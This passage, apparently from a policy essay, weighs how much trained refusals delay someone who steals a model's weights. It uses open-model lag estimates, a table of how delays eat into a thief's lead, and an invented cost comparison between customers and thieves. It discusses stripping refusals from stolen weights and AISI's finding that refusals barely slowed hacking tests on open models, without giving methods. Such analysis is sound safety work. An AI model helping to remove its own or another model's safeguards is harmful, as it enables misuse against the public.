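| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

Public tests may make open models look less far behind than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose software is sometimes faulty. If the correction is right, a four-month lag on public tests could mean a true lag of close to eight months.

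These estimates also measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, not how long they will take to match the one a thief has. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a newer closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on Epoch AI's index in November, with a score above the earlier trend.

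The table shows how much of a stolen model's lead each delay would use up if the model were stolen on the day it was released.

| Delay | 93-day lead | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 week | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days | 32% | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 97% | 74% | 42% |

Losing a day matters little at any of these leads, but losing a month does matter. A criminal group that needed three months to find an engineer and adapt a removal method could lose most of the advantage it stole the model for. It might do better to use an open model from the start, because AISI found that refusals barely interfered with its hacking tests on recent open models.

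The share of a thief's lead that a delay uses up depends on the date of the theft. If open models catch up four months after a model's release, a thief who takes it two months after release has about two months of lead left, and a 30-day delay uses up half of that. A thief who takes an unreleased prototype two months before release has about six months of lead, and the same delay uses up a sixth. A delay therefore matters least against someone who steals the newest models, as a leading state would want to do.

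The lead over open models matters less to someone who wants the model for routine work, since an older open model may be good enough. But open developers filter some knowledge out of their training data, so an open model could catch up on a general index and still be far behind on the one dangerous subject a holder cares about.

### What developers assume about stolen weights

Developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set safety measures according to a model's abilities and risks. If developers expected refusals to survive a theft, they could treat theft as a loss of intellectual property rather than a danger to the public. In 2024, RAND assumed otherwise and wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", though its judgement doesn't bind any developer.

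Developers' actions suggest they agree. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with its refusals trained away, which would have made little sense if the company expected the refusals to last. Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, partly for security, but this is weaker evidence because the company could have had purely commercial reasons for protecting its weights.

RAND also mentions planning to limit the harm after a theft, though its study doesn't cover this. A short delay from refusals could be more useful to an owner that has such a plan. If it discovers the theft quickly, it could warn the makers of vulnerable software and use its own copy of the model to look for the flaws the thief is likely to find. A day's delay at the start gives it no chance to respond if it doesn't discover the theft for six months.

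### Thieves and ordinary users

Safety training can be well worth doing even if it hardly slows a thief. Most people who might misuse a commercial model use it through the developer's service and can't change the weights, so they face a refusal again with each harmful request. The developer can also ban them if they keep trying.

Suppose customers make 1,000 seriously harmful requests a day and trained refusals stop 900 of them, or 328,500 a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights. The thief would make 1,000 such requests a day, but refusals would delay the thief by one day. Refusals would then stop an expected 0.01 × 1,000, or ten, of the thief's requests a year. Even if each of those requests were 1,000 times as harmful as a customer's, refusals would still prevent about 33 times as much harm from customers as from thieves.

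These numbers are invented, and a single catastrophic theft could outweigh them. But a developer doesn't need to know whether it would to justify ordinary safety training, because the benefit from customers is enough and any delay to a thief is an additional benefit.

Tamper resistance adds no protection against customers who can't access the weights, so a developer considering a method like TAR has to justify the model's lost ability almost entirely by the delay it would impose on people who hold a copy. Spending on weight security also has to be justified by its effect on people who would otherwise get a copy, but it can prevent the theft altogether, which protects even against those who would need only a day to remove the refusals.
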